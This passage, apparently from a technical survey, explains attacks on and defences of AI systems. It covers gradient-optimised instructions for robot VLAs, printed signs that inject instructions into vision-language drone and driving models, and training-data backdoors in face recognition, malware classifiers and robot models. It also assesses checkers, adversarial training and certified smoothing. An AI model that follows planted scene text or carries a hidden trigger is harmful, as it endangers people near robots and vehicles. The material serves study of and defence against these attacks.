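Robey's team told NVIDIA, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree about the results before publishing, but the paper reports no changes to their products. The team tested only language models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to robots that use newer ones.

### Optimised text for VLAs

A VLA that outputs only movements has no spoken reply in which to refuse. Its instruction is also an input like the camera picture, so an attacker who knows the model can optimise the text to produce a chosen movement. For a model that divides movements into bins, he looks for the text t that maximises

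Σₖ log P(bₖ | picture, t)

where bₖ is the bin he wants for the kth number in the movement. Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. The attacker therefore uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tries them, and keeps the one that raises the total most. This method, *greedy coordinate gradient*, comes from attacks on chatbots.

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) applied the attack to VLAs in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, and produced chosen movements using text that didn't sound harmful. A filter that looks for violent requests would not detect such text. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes a version that targets the words a robot relies on most, such as those identifying an object or its position. It also includes attacks that change the instruction without using the gradient.

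These attacks are less practical against a stranger's robot. The attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradient, and must be able to enter text. Optimised text can also be gibberish, which is hard to say aloud to a robot that accepts only voice commands.

### Printed signs as instructions

An attacker who cannot speak to a robot may still be able to misdirect it with a written sign. Some experimental drones and cars choose a landing site or decide whether to drive on by using a *vision-language model*, which answers questions about pictures. The model can read text in the scene and may follow it as an instruction, for the same reason that a malware scanner can follow text planted in a file.

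Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, optimised signs to exploit this. Their attacker knows the developer's instructions and can query the model, but doesn't know its internals. A language model first suggests a few short phrases. A search then chooses the phrase and colours that work on the largest number of pictures:

maximise over s Σᵢ 1[ f(p, Iᵢ + s) = yᵢ ]

s is the sign, Iᵢ + s is picture i with the sign in it, p is the developer's instructions, f is the model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The search tries many signs, keeps the best and then tries more like them.

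A sign works more often from new viewpoints when it is optimised for many pictures. When the researchers optimised signs for single pictures of a landing site, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer for 84% of those pictures but only 48% of new ones. With signs optimised for many pictures, it gave the wrong answer for 71% of new ones.

The researchers tested three tasks on pictures that the search had not used. In the first, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, DriveLM, a driving system, decides what a car should do, for example at a crossing with pedestrians. In the third, CloudTrack, a drone system, looks for a particular police car. They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car, either on or beside the vehicle blocking its path. The table shows the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

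| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL, a smaller open model, possibly because it reads text better. In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o's output stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing test, good words in plain colours succeeded about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for badly chosen words in optimised colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 73% on the pictures used in the search.

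The figures for the robot car measure how often the model issued the wrong command on photographs from the car's camera, not how often the car crashed. The comparison without a sign also left out the object that held it, and no test used harmless text, so some of the effect could come from having something unfamiliar in view. That is unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to about 90%, but it makes the smaller increases for InternVL harder to interpret.

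A separate test used a flight simulator in which the drone's decision determined where it landed. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign labelling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This is better evidence of physical consequences than single pictures, though every run used the same two roofs and flight path. The paper's highest advertised rate, 95.5% for CloudTrack, doesn't match its detailed results, which give 91% to 92% for GPT-4o and at most 92.5% for InternVL.

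### Commercial robots and ordinary hacking

Later demonstrations on commercial robots combine misleading a language model with conventional hacking. *Skynet Starter Kit*, the description of a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's 2025 congress, says that one spoken or typed sentence subverted the language model on a Unitree humanoid. The researchers then used the model to run their own code with full control of the robot. If a language model can run commands on the robot's computer, an attacker who misleads it can do far more than choose among permitted movements.

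Press accounts can leave it unclear which kind of attack took place. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, where people took over robots through voice commands or wireless links. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that a researcher from the security firm Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, and that the robot then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. The account doesn't establish that he used speech.

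Many robots also have flaws unrelated to learned models. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes bugs in the Unitree G1 humanoid, including one that lets a compromised robot attack others over Bluetooth. Unitree fixed a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months. Engineers can repair flaws such as a missing ownership check, but they have no equivalent fix for a planner that accepts a reworded request.

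### Checking the plan

Designers can have a separate program check the planned actions instead of relying on the planner to refuse. If this program never receives the conversation, a role-play cannot influence it directly. It could enforce a rule such as "never move a blade within half a metre of a person", but it would need reliable information about where people are.

Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Popular Science describes PROTEA, a system presented in 2026 that uses a language model to judge each step in light of earlier ones. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put somebody's medication in it. One of the developers calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate" at detecting harmful plans, so it may still make mistakes. A checker based on a language model may also misjudge an unusual plan for the same reasons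 as the planner.

Using LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler check that compared the meaning of the robot's reply with its actions. It cut the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21%, but lowered the success rate of the attack that didn't name the harmful result by only two percentage points. In that attack, the model agrees to the request and then carries it out, so there is no contradiction to detect.

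### Limits that the planner cannot change

Robey and colleagues call for hard physical constraints that take account of the robot's surroundings. A speed limit is a simple example. The energy of a moving robot is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 15-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres per second has 30 joules, but at 0.5 metres per second it has less than 2. A force limit can also stop an arm from pressing harder when it meets resistance.

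The planner must not be able to override the limits. On the Go2, one of the planner's permitted actions switched off obstacle avoidance, and the researchers used it to make the robot walk into things. The Jackal's planner could not override the conventional software beneath it. But limits on speed and force would not stop a robot from spying on people or blocking an emergency exit, two of the tasks that RoboPAIR got both robots to accept.

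### Text that a robot has to read

A developer could tell the model to treat all text in the scene as data, or remove the text before the image reaches the model. Burbano and colleagues did not test either defence, but they argue that removing text would prevent robots from responding to legitimate signs. Self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. Accepting only authenticated instructions could work in a home with a few known users, but is unlikely to work on a public street.

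Treating text as data also solves only part of the problem. The sign on the simulated roof gave false information about safety, and the one in the CloudTrack test marked a civilian car as a police car. A model that doesn't follow instructions in signs could still process this false information as true. Designers could program the drone to land only where its own sensors detect a clear, flat surface, regardless of any sign. Identifying a police car is harder because the markings are part of what the drone has to look for. It would need other evidence, such as a number plate or a radio signal.

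## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker with access to a model's training data can change the model so that an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, may later be enough to make it fail.

### Degrading a model or planting a backdoor

Some poisoning attacks only make a model worse, and an operator who tests the model before using it will probably notice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that most earlier research assumed the attacker controlled a large share of the training data, such as 20%.

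A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until the trigger appears. Let x be an ordinary input with the correct answer y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and y* the answer the attacker wants. If a share α of the training examples carries the trigger, training the model f minimises

(1 − α) · average L(f(x), y) + α · average L(f(T(x)), y*)

where L is the loss. The left-hand term is ordinary accuracy, and the right-hand term is the trigger condition. A large model can satisfy both, because the trigger tells it which answer to give. The attacker doesn't have to run this optimisation, since the victim does so by training on the poisoned data. Testing on clean data measures only the left-hand term, so a model with a perfect backdoor can score as well as one without.

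### Where outsiders can reach the data

Companies build face recognition systems from photographs on the web, so anyone who posts a picture may be supplying training data. Clearview AI, for example, had collected more than 3 billion photographs, according to *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020).

Malware detectors learn partly from files on shared platforms. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, point out that anyone can upload files to these platforms, and that a detector's developers have too many files to examine each one closely. Labels often come from antivirus engines, so a malicious file that evades the engines can enter the training data with the wrong label.

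Robot developers often take a published model and retrain it on recorded demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the correct movements. An attacker could publish poisoned demonstrations or a model that contains a backdoor. Publishing a model gives the attacker more control, because he also decides how to train it.

### Glasses as a trigger

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in face recognition networks trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They added glasses to pictures of various people and labelled them all as one target person. The attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data.

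With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned pictures were enough to make the network identify about 90% of pictures of other people wearing the sunglasses as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. Different glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

The 57 poisoned pictures made up less than 0.01% of the training set. But the average person had only about 470 pictures, so the poisoned ones would make up about 11% of the pictures labeled as the target. That gave the network many chances to learn to associate the sunglasses with that person.

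The attacker can also make the trigger faint in the training pictures and clear during the attack. With 57 training pictures, purple sunglasses at 20% opacity worked more than 90% of the time. Large black-framed reading glasses worked only 7.25% of the time with the same number of pictures at the same opacity, probably because they cover less of the face. With 577 pictures, every pair tested worked more than 90% of the time.

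An even smaller attack used five slightly altered copies of one photograph, labelled with another person's name. The network then gave that name to the photograph every time. But the researchers tested only the same photograph with faint noise, so the result is weak evidence that the person in it could pass as somebody else in front of a camera.

For a physical test, the researchers photographed five people from five angles, wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses. The poisoned data had to include real photographs of other people in the same glasses as well as edited pictures. With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked in all five photographs of two people. For the other three people, the sunglasses still failed in some photographs with 200 poisoned pictures.

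These networks choose from a fixed list of people. A matcher that stores templates usually doesn't retrain its embedding network when somebody enrols, so an attacker would have to poison the data used to train that network.

### Cloaked photographs

Some privacy tools use poisoning against companies that collect photographs without permission. Fawkes makes small changes, called a *cloak*, to a user's photographs before they go online. For each photograph x, it chooses a photograph x_T of a very different-looking person and searches for the change δ that minimises

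distance( Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ) )

while keeping δ too small to notice. Φ is a network that computes face embeddings. A company that collects the cloaked photographs associates the user's name with the wrong part of the embedding space. An ordinary picture from a street camera then has an embedding far from the cloaked ones, and the system picks somebody else.

Shan and colleagues report that Fawkes prevented recognition in at least 95% of tests. It worked every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ after the researchers supplied cloaked photographs of themselves. They acknowledge that users cannot control every picture of themselves, since friends, employers and news sites post them too. When half of the training pictures were uncloaked, Fawkes still worked more than 80% of the time, but only with the help of a second, invented identity.

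Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool of this kind can give lasting protection. Someone who wears adversarial glasses can change the design when the matcher changes, but a cloak is fixed once a company has copied the photograph, and the company can choose its network afterwards. If each new network had an independent 20% chance of defeating a cloak, the cloak would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten networks. Faces change slowly, so old photographs remain useful for years.

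The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of celebrities. Fawkes, first released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a face recognition network from March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had retrained on faces. CLIP is a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. A company could therefore defeat the cloaks without knowing they existed, by switching networks and recomputing the embeddings of its stored photographs.

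A company can run the public cloaking tool on other people's photographs and train its network to give cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person similar embeddings. In tests, a network trained this way identified the tool's users with high accuracy. The researchers could also detect cloaked pictures almost perfectly. Shan and colleagues had found that their cloaks resisted several methods of detection and removal, but their tests could not rule out better methods.

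A tool that made secret, random changes for each user might prevent this kind of retraining, but the company could still wait for a better network. Cloaking may help against someone who never updates their software, but users cannot know whether that is the case. Cloaking does harm if it persuades people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that users need laws restricting face recognition.

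### Harmless programs that carry a trigger

A malware author who uploads files usually cannot choose their labels. *Clean-label poisoning* avoids this problem. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the defender correctly labels them harmless. If the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, the attacker can add it to malware to help it evade detection.

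Giorgio Severi and colleagues attacked malware classifiers this way in 2021. They chose the trigger using explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's score. An attacker can use these estimates to find features that strongly affect the verdict, then build the trigger from the ones he can change. For Windows programs, Severi's team found that only 17 of the 2,381 EMBER features can change without breaking the file, a finding that Yang and colleagues adopt.

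A trigger made from influential features may fool a classifier even without poisoning. Yang and colleagues used the same changes in attacks with and without poisoning, so their figures can be used to check this. Their attacker knew 10% of the original training data and computed one change to add to every malicious program. The table gives the share of malware that the classifier accepted as harmless.

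| Programs and permitted change | Ordinary classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small change (limit 0.25) | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest change (limit 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features added | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features added | 98.9% | almost 100% |

To poison the classifiers, the attacker added 1,000 Windows files or 4,000 Android files to their training data. The poisoning helped when the attacker could make only small changes, but large changes worked almost as well without it. A backdoor's success rate therefore shows little about the effect of poisoning unless researchers also test the trigger on an unpoisoned model. The attacks changed lists of features rather than working programs.

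### Attacking the choice of new training data

Developers have to retrain malware classifiers as software changes, but analysts cannot check every new file. A *drift detector* selects the files least like the existing training data for analysts to examine and add to the next training set. An attacker may therefore want his poisoned files to look unusual at first, so that the detector selects them, but his malware must not look unusual later, or an analyst will examine it.

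Yang and colleagues tested two drift detectors, both of which use learned models. CADE turns each file into a short embedding and measures its distance d from the centre of each class. If d̃ is the typical distance for training files in that class and b is a constant, the score is

|d − d̃| / (b · d̃)

CADE flags a file as unusual if it scores high for both the harmless and the malicious class. The other detector, Transcendent, uses the file's distance from the boundary between the classes. A malicious file deep on the harmless side, but far from any known program, can therefore pass Transcendent and still be flagged by CADE.

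An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the drift detector, CADE, left it out of the month's 500 most unusual files. Larger changes to the malware generally made the classifier easier to fool but could also make CADE more likely to flag it, so the overall success rate sometimes fell.

Adding more poisoned files could also reduce the attack's success. According to the researchers, this is because the model behind CADE must be able to reconstruct each file from its embedding. It cannot fit many different poisoned files close to the centre of the harmless class, so it moves files with the trigger farther away. In one Windows test, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of the attacker's malware from the centre. With a larger model, the distance fell slightly, so defenders cannot rely on this effect.

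The inspection budget of 500 files was generous. It covered about 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android files, and a busy security company would probably have to check a smaller share. But the researchers also gave the attacker an advantage by assuming that every file added in retraining was his.

### Evasive malware with the wrong label

An attacker doesn't need a deliberately chosen trigger if the defender mislabels the attacker's files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) tested this using malware altered by five automatic tools. Košťál and Jureček published 77,943 altered files in two sets, one sorted by malware family and the other by type, such as spyware.

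Not all of these files are evasive. The classifier used to select them, an EMBER model from 2018, missed 72,450, but it had already missed about 34,800 of the original files. A better measure is that it missed 95% of the 43,954 files it had caught before they were altered. The researchers did not check whether the altered programs still worked. Newer detectors were much harder to fool, and the tools had little success against the EMBER2024 model. On the original files sorted by family, that model caught 97.6%, while the 2018 model caught only 42%.

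The researchers then trained new classifiers on data that included some of the altered files. They labelled a share of these files harmless, to simulate labels from another detector that had missed them. In the set sorted by family, a classifier trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware in the test. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the new classifier missed 92.8% of that malware. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

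The altered files had no single trigger, but each tool leaves similar traces in the files it alters, such as sections copied from the same harmless programs. The classifier may have learned to treat those traces as signs of harmless software, which would work much like a backdoor.

However, the jump to 92.8% came from a fragile classifier. Even before poisoning, it caught only 28% of the malware in the set sorted by type, probably because it had learned from few malware families. The result also depends on every added file having fooled the detector that supplied the labels. When at most 10% of the added files had the wrong label, the new classifier usually caught more altered malware than before. Most leading antivirus products resisted these files, so accidental mislabelling on this scale is unlikely if good products supply the labels. An attacker could still test files first and upload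 only those that fool the labelling system.

### Objects and words that trigger a robot

BadVLA, a 2025 attack by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, trains a vision-language-action model to fail when a trigger appears. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran it under the same conditions as other attacks and added their own, BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a sequence of movements the attacker chose. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by adding the trigger and replacing the correct movements. The table gives average success rates on four sets of simulated tasks.

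| Attack | Trigger | Intended result | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Patch of pixels | Task fails | 100% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| BadVLA | Red mug | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| TabVLA | Red dot | Gripper opens | 97% | 73.8% | 94% |
| TabVLA | The word "carefully" | Gripper opens | 94.5% | 95% | 95.3% |
| BackdoorVLA | Popcorn container and the word "magic" | Chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

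BadVLA's attack success rates include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. This matters most for weak models, such as a SpatialVLA model with the BackdoorVLA backdoor, which completed only 19% of the longest tasks when no trigger was present.

BackdoorVLA's average of 58.4% is more informative, because a robot is unlikely to carry out a chosen sequence by accident. The word alone worked 66.7% of the time, and the container alone 46.2%. But someone who can add a word to a robot's instructions can often give it a different instruction instead. Leaving an object on a table doesn't require access to the instructions, so the 46.2% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can reach only the robot's surroundings.

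Li and colleagues also tested π0-fast on a real arm, with a blue cube and the word "magic" as the trigger. The arm carried out the attacker's sequence, such as putting fried chicken on a plate instead of in a rubbish bin, in 50% of trials. Without the trigger, it completed its normal task only 60% of the time. TabVLA succeeded in 20% of trials on the arm.

BackdoorVLA's success rate rose during training and later fell, and the researchers chose how long to train partly to suit the attack. An attacker who publishes a finished model can also choose the length of training, but one who only contributes demonstrations cannot. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger from downloaded models than from poisoned public data.

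### Filtering data and detecting backdoors

Simple data filters did not stop the face recognition backdoors. Chen and colleagues considered looking for people with too many pictures, but the number per person already varied widely before any poisoning. They also removed the 5% of pictures that differed most from the training set's average, but none of those were poisoned. A better check might use a trusted face matcher to compare each picture with others under the same name, since the poisoned pictures showed other people's faces. That wouldn't help against clean-label poisoning of a malware classifier, where the labels are correct.

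Starting from a network trained on clean data protects against some triggers better than others. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer on poisoned data, the purple sunglasses trigger needed 230 poisoned pictures to work 93% of the time, about four times as many as before. But a faint random pattern spread over the whole picture worked almost every time with only 11.

A defender can also try to repair the finished model. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes the parts of the network that respond little to clean inputs, then trains it further on clean data. The paper also reproduces the sunglasses attack, in a version that worked every time while the network still recognised 97.8% of ordinary pictures. The repair requires clean data the defender can trust, which may be hard to find if the original source was poisoned.

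Li and colleagues tested several defences against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA while the robot was in use. Adding noise to the camera images or randomly changing the instruction did not reduce the attack's 75% success rate. A language model that checked instructions for triggers only lowered it to 55%, even though the trigger was an unusual word. An ordinary word such as "carefully" would presumably be harder to detect. Adding a safety instruction to each request stopped the attack completely but also made the robot fail every normal task.

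## Robust training and certified guarantees

A developer can train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, or design it so that a mathematical proof guarantees a limit on what an attack can do. Either approach usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

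min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part attacks the model by searching for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part trains the model as usual on the altered inputs. The search can only approximate the worst change, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a model is safe.

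The method requires a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the researchers ran seven steps of projected gradient descent on every picture, changing each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Each training update therefore took about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The network also has to be large, because small networks trained on strong attacks learned to give every image the same label.

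A large network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified only 45.8% correctly when a 20-step attack altered the pictures.

The protection is mostly limited to changes like those in training, because the inner search covers only changes in S. A network trained on handwritten digits with ε at 0.3 withstood changes up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Networks trained on large one-step changes learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this method produces, and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The fine-tuned robot controllers described earlier may have a similar weakness.

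### Attackers who know the defence

In an *adaptive evaluation*, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against all of it. Unlike many other tests, Mądry and colleagues' test meets this standard, because its attack used the gradients of the defended network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A defence may block only the method a standard attack uses and remain vulnerable to others.

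The difference is greatest when the defence adds a second model that flags suspicious inputs. An *oblivious* attack ignores this model and only tries to fool the first one. An adaptive attack looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is small when the malware detector classifies x′ as harmless, and g is the second model's suspicion score. The attacker tries several values of the weight λ until both models accept the input.

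Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked seven defended Android malware detectors and one undefended network. The detectors use 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Their attack, σ-binary, first computes a fractional change for each feature. Because the features can only be on or off, it then switches them, starting with those that have the largest computed changes, until the malware evades detection.

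PAD-SMA, a defence that combines adversarial training with a second model, kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 earlier gradient attacks. The oblivious version of σ-binary evaded it in 3.32% of cases and the adaptive version in 94.56%. The table gives the adaptive results for five of the eight detectors. Detectors with a second model treat every app that model flags as malware.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Harmless apps flagged | Evaded with at most 10 changes | Evaded with no limit |
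|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Training on one type of attack (AT-rFGSM) | 96.2% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 99.5% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 94.9% | 9.6% | 23.3% | 96.6% |
| Second model only (ICNN) | 93.7% | 10.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Both (PAD-SMA) | 94.4% | 10.4% | 36.3% | 94.6% |

The second model alone gave no protection and more than tripled the false alarms. Training on a mixture of attacks made small changes much less effective, but the resulting model would flag about ten of the 100 harmless apps on a phone, instead of three. With enough changes, the attack got past every defence nearly every time. These rates were measured on altered feature lists rather than on working apps.

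### A contest for face recognition defences

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics. Teams could build a detector for altered photographs or a face matcher that still works on them. The organisers supplied ten kinds of attack for training and tested the entries on four, three of them new. Two of the four used gradients. Of the other two, one drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other changed the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible damage.

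The winning detector missed 0.19% of altered photographs and wrongly flagged 3.5% of unaltered ones. Its developers trained it to score each of the ten kinds of attack separately, then added up the scores. Another team's detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of unaltered photographs but missed 8.7% of altered ones. The grid of lines was the hardest attack for the detectors to recognise.

The matchers did worse. The table gives each one's equal error rate on unaltered photographs and the success rates of three dodging attacks.

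| Defence | Error rate without attack | Gradient attack (SI-FGSM) | Grid of lines | Changed bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the picture | 4.1% | 14.0% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Restoring the picture with a neural network | 12.9% | 20.8% | 73.2% | almost 100% |
| Adversarial training | 39.2% | 41.3% | 53.8% | 95.0% |

The adversarially trained matcher came last overall, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training. Its error rate without an attack was 39.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The winning team had started from a network already trained on a large collection of faces. The published results don't include undefended versions of the matchers, so nobody can work out how much the blurring helped or how much it reduced ordinary accuracy.

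The contest's organisers computed the gradient attacks against a separate ArcFace model and used the same pictures on every entry, so it was not an adaptive evaluation either. An attacker who knew about the blurring could account for it when optimising the attack, as designers of printed patterns already do for camera blur.

### Many noisy copies and one vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change to the input within a stated bound, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. *Randomised smoothing* can give such a guarantee for any classifier. It makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the method returns the most common label.

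Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

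The proof works because noisy copies of an input largely overlap with noisy copies of a slightly altered input. With two classes, a change of length d can lower the winning class's probability from pA to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.2 can lower it from 0.9 to about 0.68 at worst, so the class still wins the vote. A change of length 0.32 can lower it to 0.5, and the guarantee does not cover larger changes.

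Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the computer estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This took 110 seconds per picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Labelling a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can increase this rate by bringing the vote close to a tie.

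| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides details the classifier needs to recognise the picture.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover glasses or signs

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows one colour value in one pixel to change by about 82 of 255 steps, or 100 values to change by about eight steps each. Printed glasses that cover 8% of a 112-by-112 colour picture change far more, affecting about 3,000 values. If each value changes by 0.3, the total change has a length of 0.3 × √3,000, or about 16, which is about 50 times the radius. Stickers on a stop sign also make large changes in a small area.

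Cohen and colleagues also show that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer, so no proof based only on those shares could certify a larger radius. The certificate doesn't rule out that a pair of glasses could fool a smoothed face matcher, but it doesn't show that every pair would. To certify a model against patches, a developer can instead hide most of the picture in each copy, so that a small patch appears in only a few of them.

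### Deleted bytes and voting chunks

Adding noise to byte values makes little sense because they are codes rather than quantities. The certifiable malware detectors tested in EXE-Bench instead hide or separate parts of the file, and most of them ranked low.

Random deletion removes most of the bytes from each copy of a file. Suppose every byte has a 97% chance of deletion and the attacker rewrites or inserts ten bytes. All ten disappear in 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of copies, so the classifier receives the same input for those copies as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most 26% of the votes. If 90% of copies were classified as malicious before the attack, at least 64% still are, which is still a majority. By the same calculation, the guarantee covers changes of up to 16 bytes, far fewer than the megabytes that some attacks add.

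With chunk voting, each chunk of the file gets one vote. If 15 of 20 chunks look malicious, an attacker who rewrites four of them still loses 11 to 9, but one who can lengthen the file can add 11 harmless chunks and win 16 to 15. A guarantee against rewritten bytes therefore doesn't automatically cover added ones.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the 2,381 EMBER features. The system makes 50 copies of a file's feature list, sets some groups of features to zero in each copy, adds noise to a few of the others and classifies the file by a vote across the copies. It was 99.81% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 99.75% for ordinary boosted trees. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed version scored 99.32% and the ordinary one 90.28%. Smoothing MalConv lowered its accuracy on unaltered files by 0.4 percentage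 points, but when 40% of the bytes were corrupted, the smoothed version scored 94.76%, compared with 65.54% for ordinary MalConv.

These tests were not adaptive, because they used random damage rather than changes chosen to fool the detector. Another experiment, also not adaptive, used malware rewritten by a *metamorphic engine*, a program that changes another program's code but keeps its behaviour. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, so this was not a real test of the defence.

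The certificate is also doubtful. Giri and colleagues' system leaves most feature values in any one copy without noise, but they calculate the radius with a formula from Cohen and colleagues' proof, which assumes noise on every input value. If the classifier relies heavily on a value without noise, a tiny change to it could flip most of the votes. Even if the formula held, a unanimous vote of 50 copies with σ at 0.3 would certify a radius of only about 0.3. Adding one section to a file raises the section count by one, which is outside that radius unless the features have been rescaled.

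### Detectors that ignore added content

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that limits on the size of a change don't suit malware. Nobody looks at a program's bytes the way a guard looks at a face, so an attacker can add as much as he likes. The researchers limit the direction of the change instead.

A malware detector is *monotonic* if its maliciousness score never falls when the value of a feature rises. If an attacker can raise feature values but never lower them, no permitted edit can change such a detector's verdict from malicious to harmless. The number of imported functions meets this condition when the attacker can add imports but not remove them. The guarantee holds regardless of how much the attacker knows or adds, but it fails if the attacker can lower a feature, for example by removing imports from their own source code.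 Many common features don't qualify, such as the proportion of a file made up of a particular byte, which falls when other bytes are added.

The researchers chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the source code. They also developed ERDALT, which learns suitable features from examples of attacks. If an attack replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls by one and the count for the second rises by one. ERDALT can use the sum of the two counts because it stays the same. A monotonic network then computes the score from these combined features. ERDALT's guarantee would hold only if its training examples included the effect of every possible edit, so the researchers call it empirically robust rather than certified.

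In the table, the *area under the curve* (AUC) is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of 200 malicious programs that the detector still caught under each of the eight attacks.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75% |
| Boosted trees, adversarially trained | EMBER | 97.6% | about 95% |
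| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96% |
| ERDALT, adversarially trained | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
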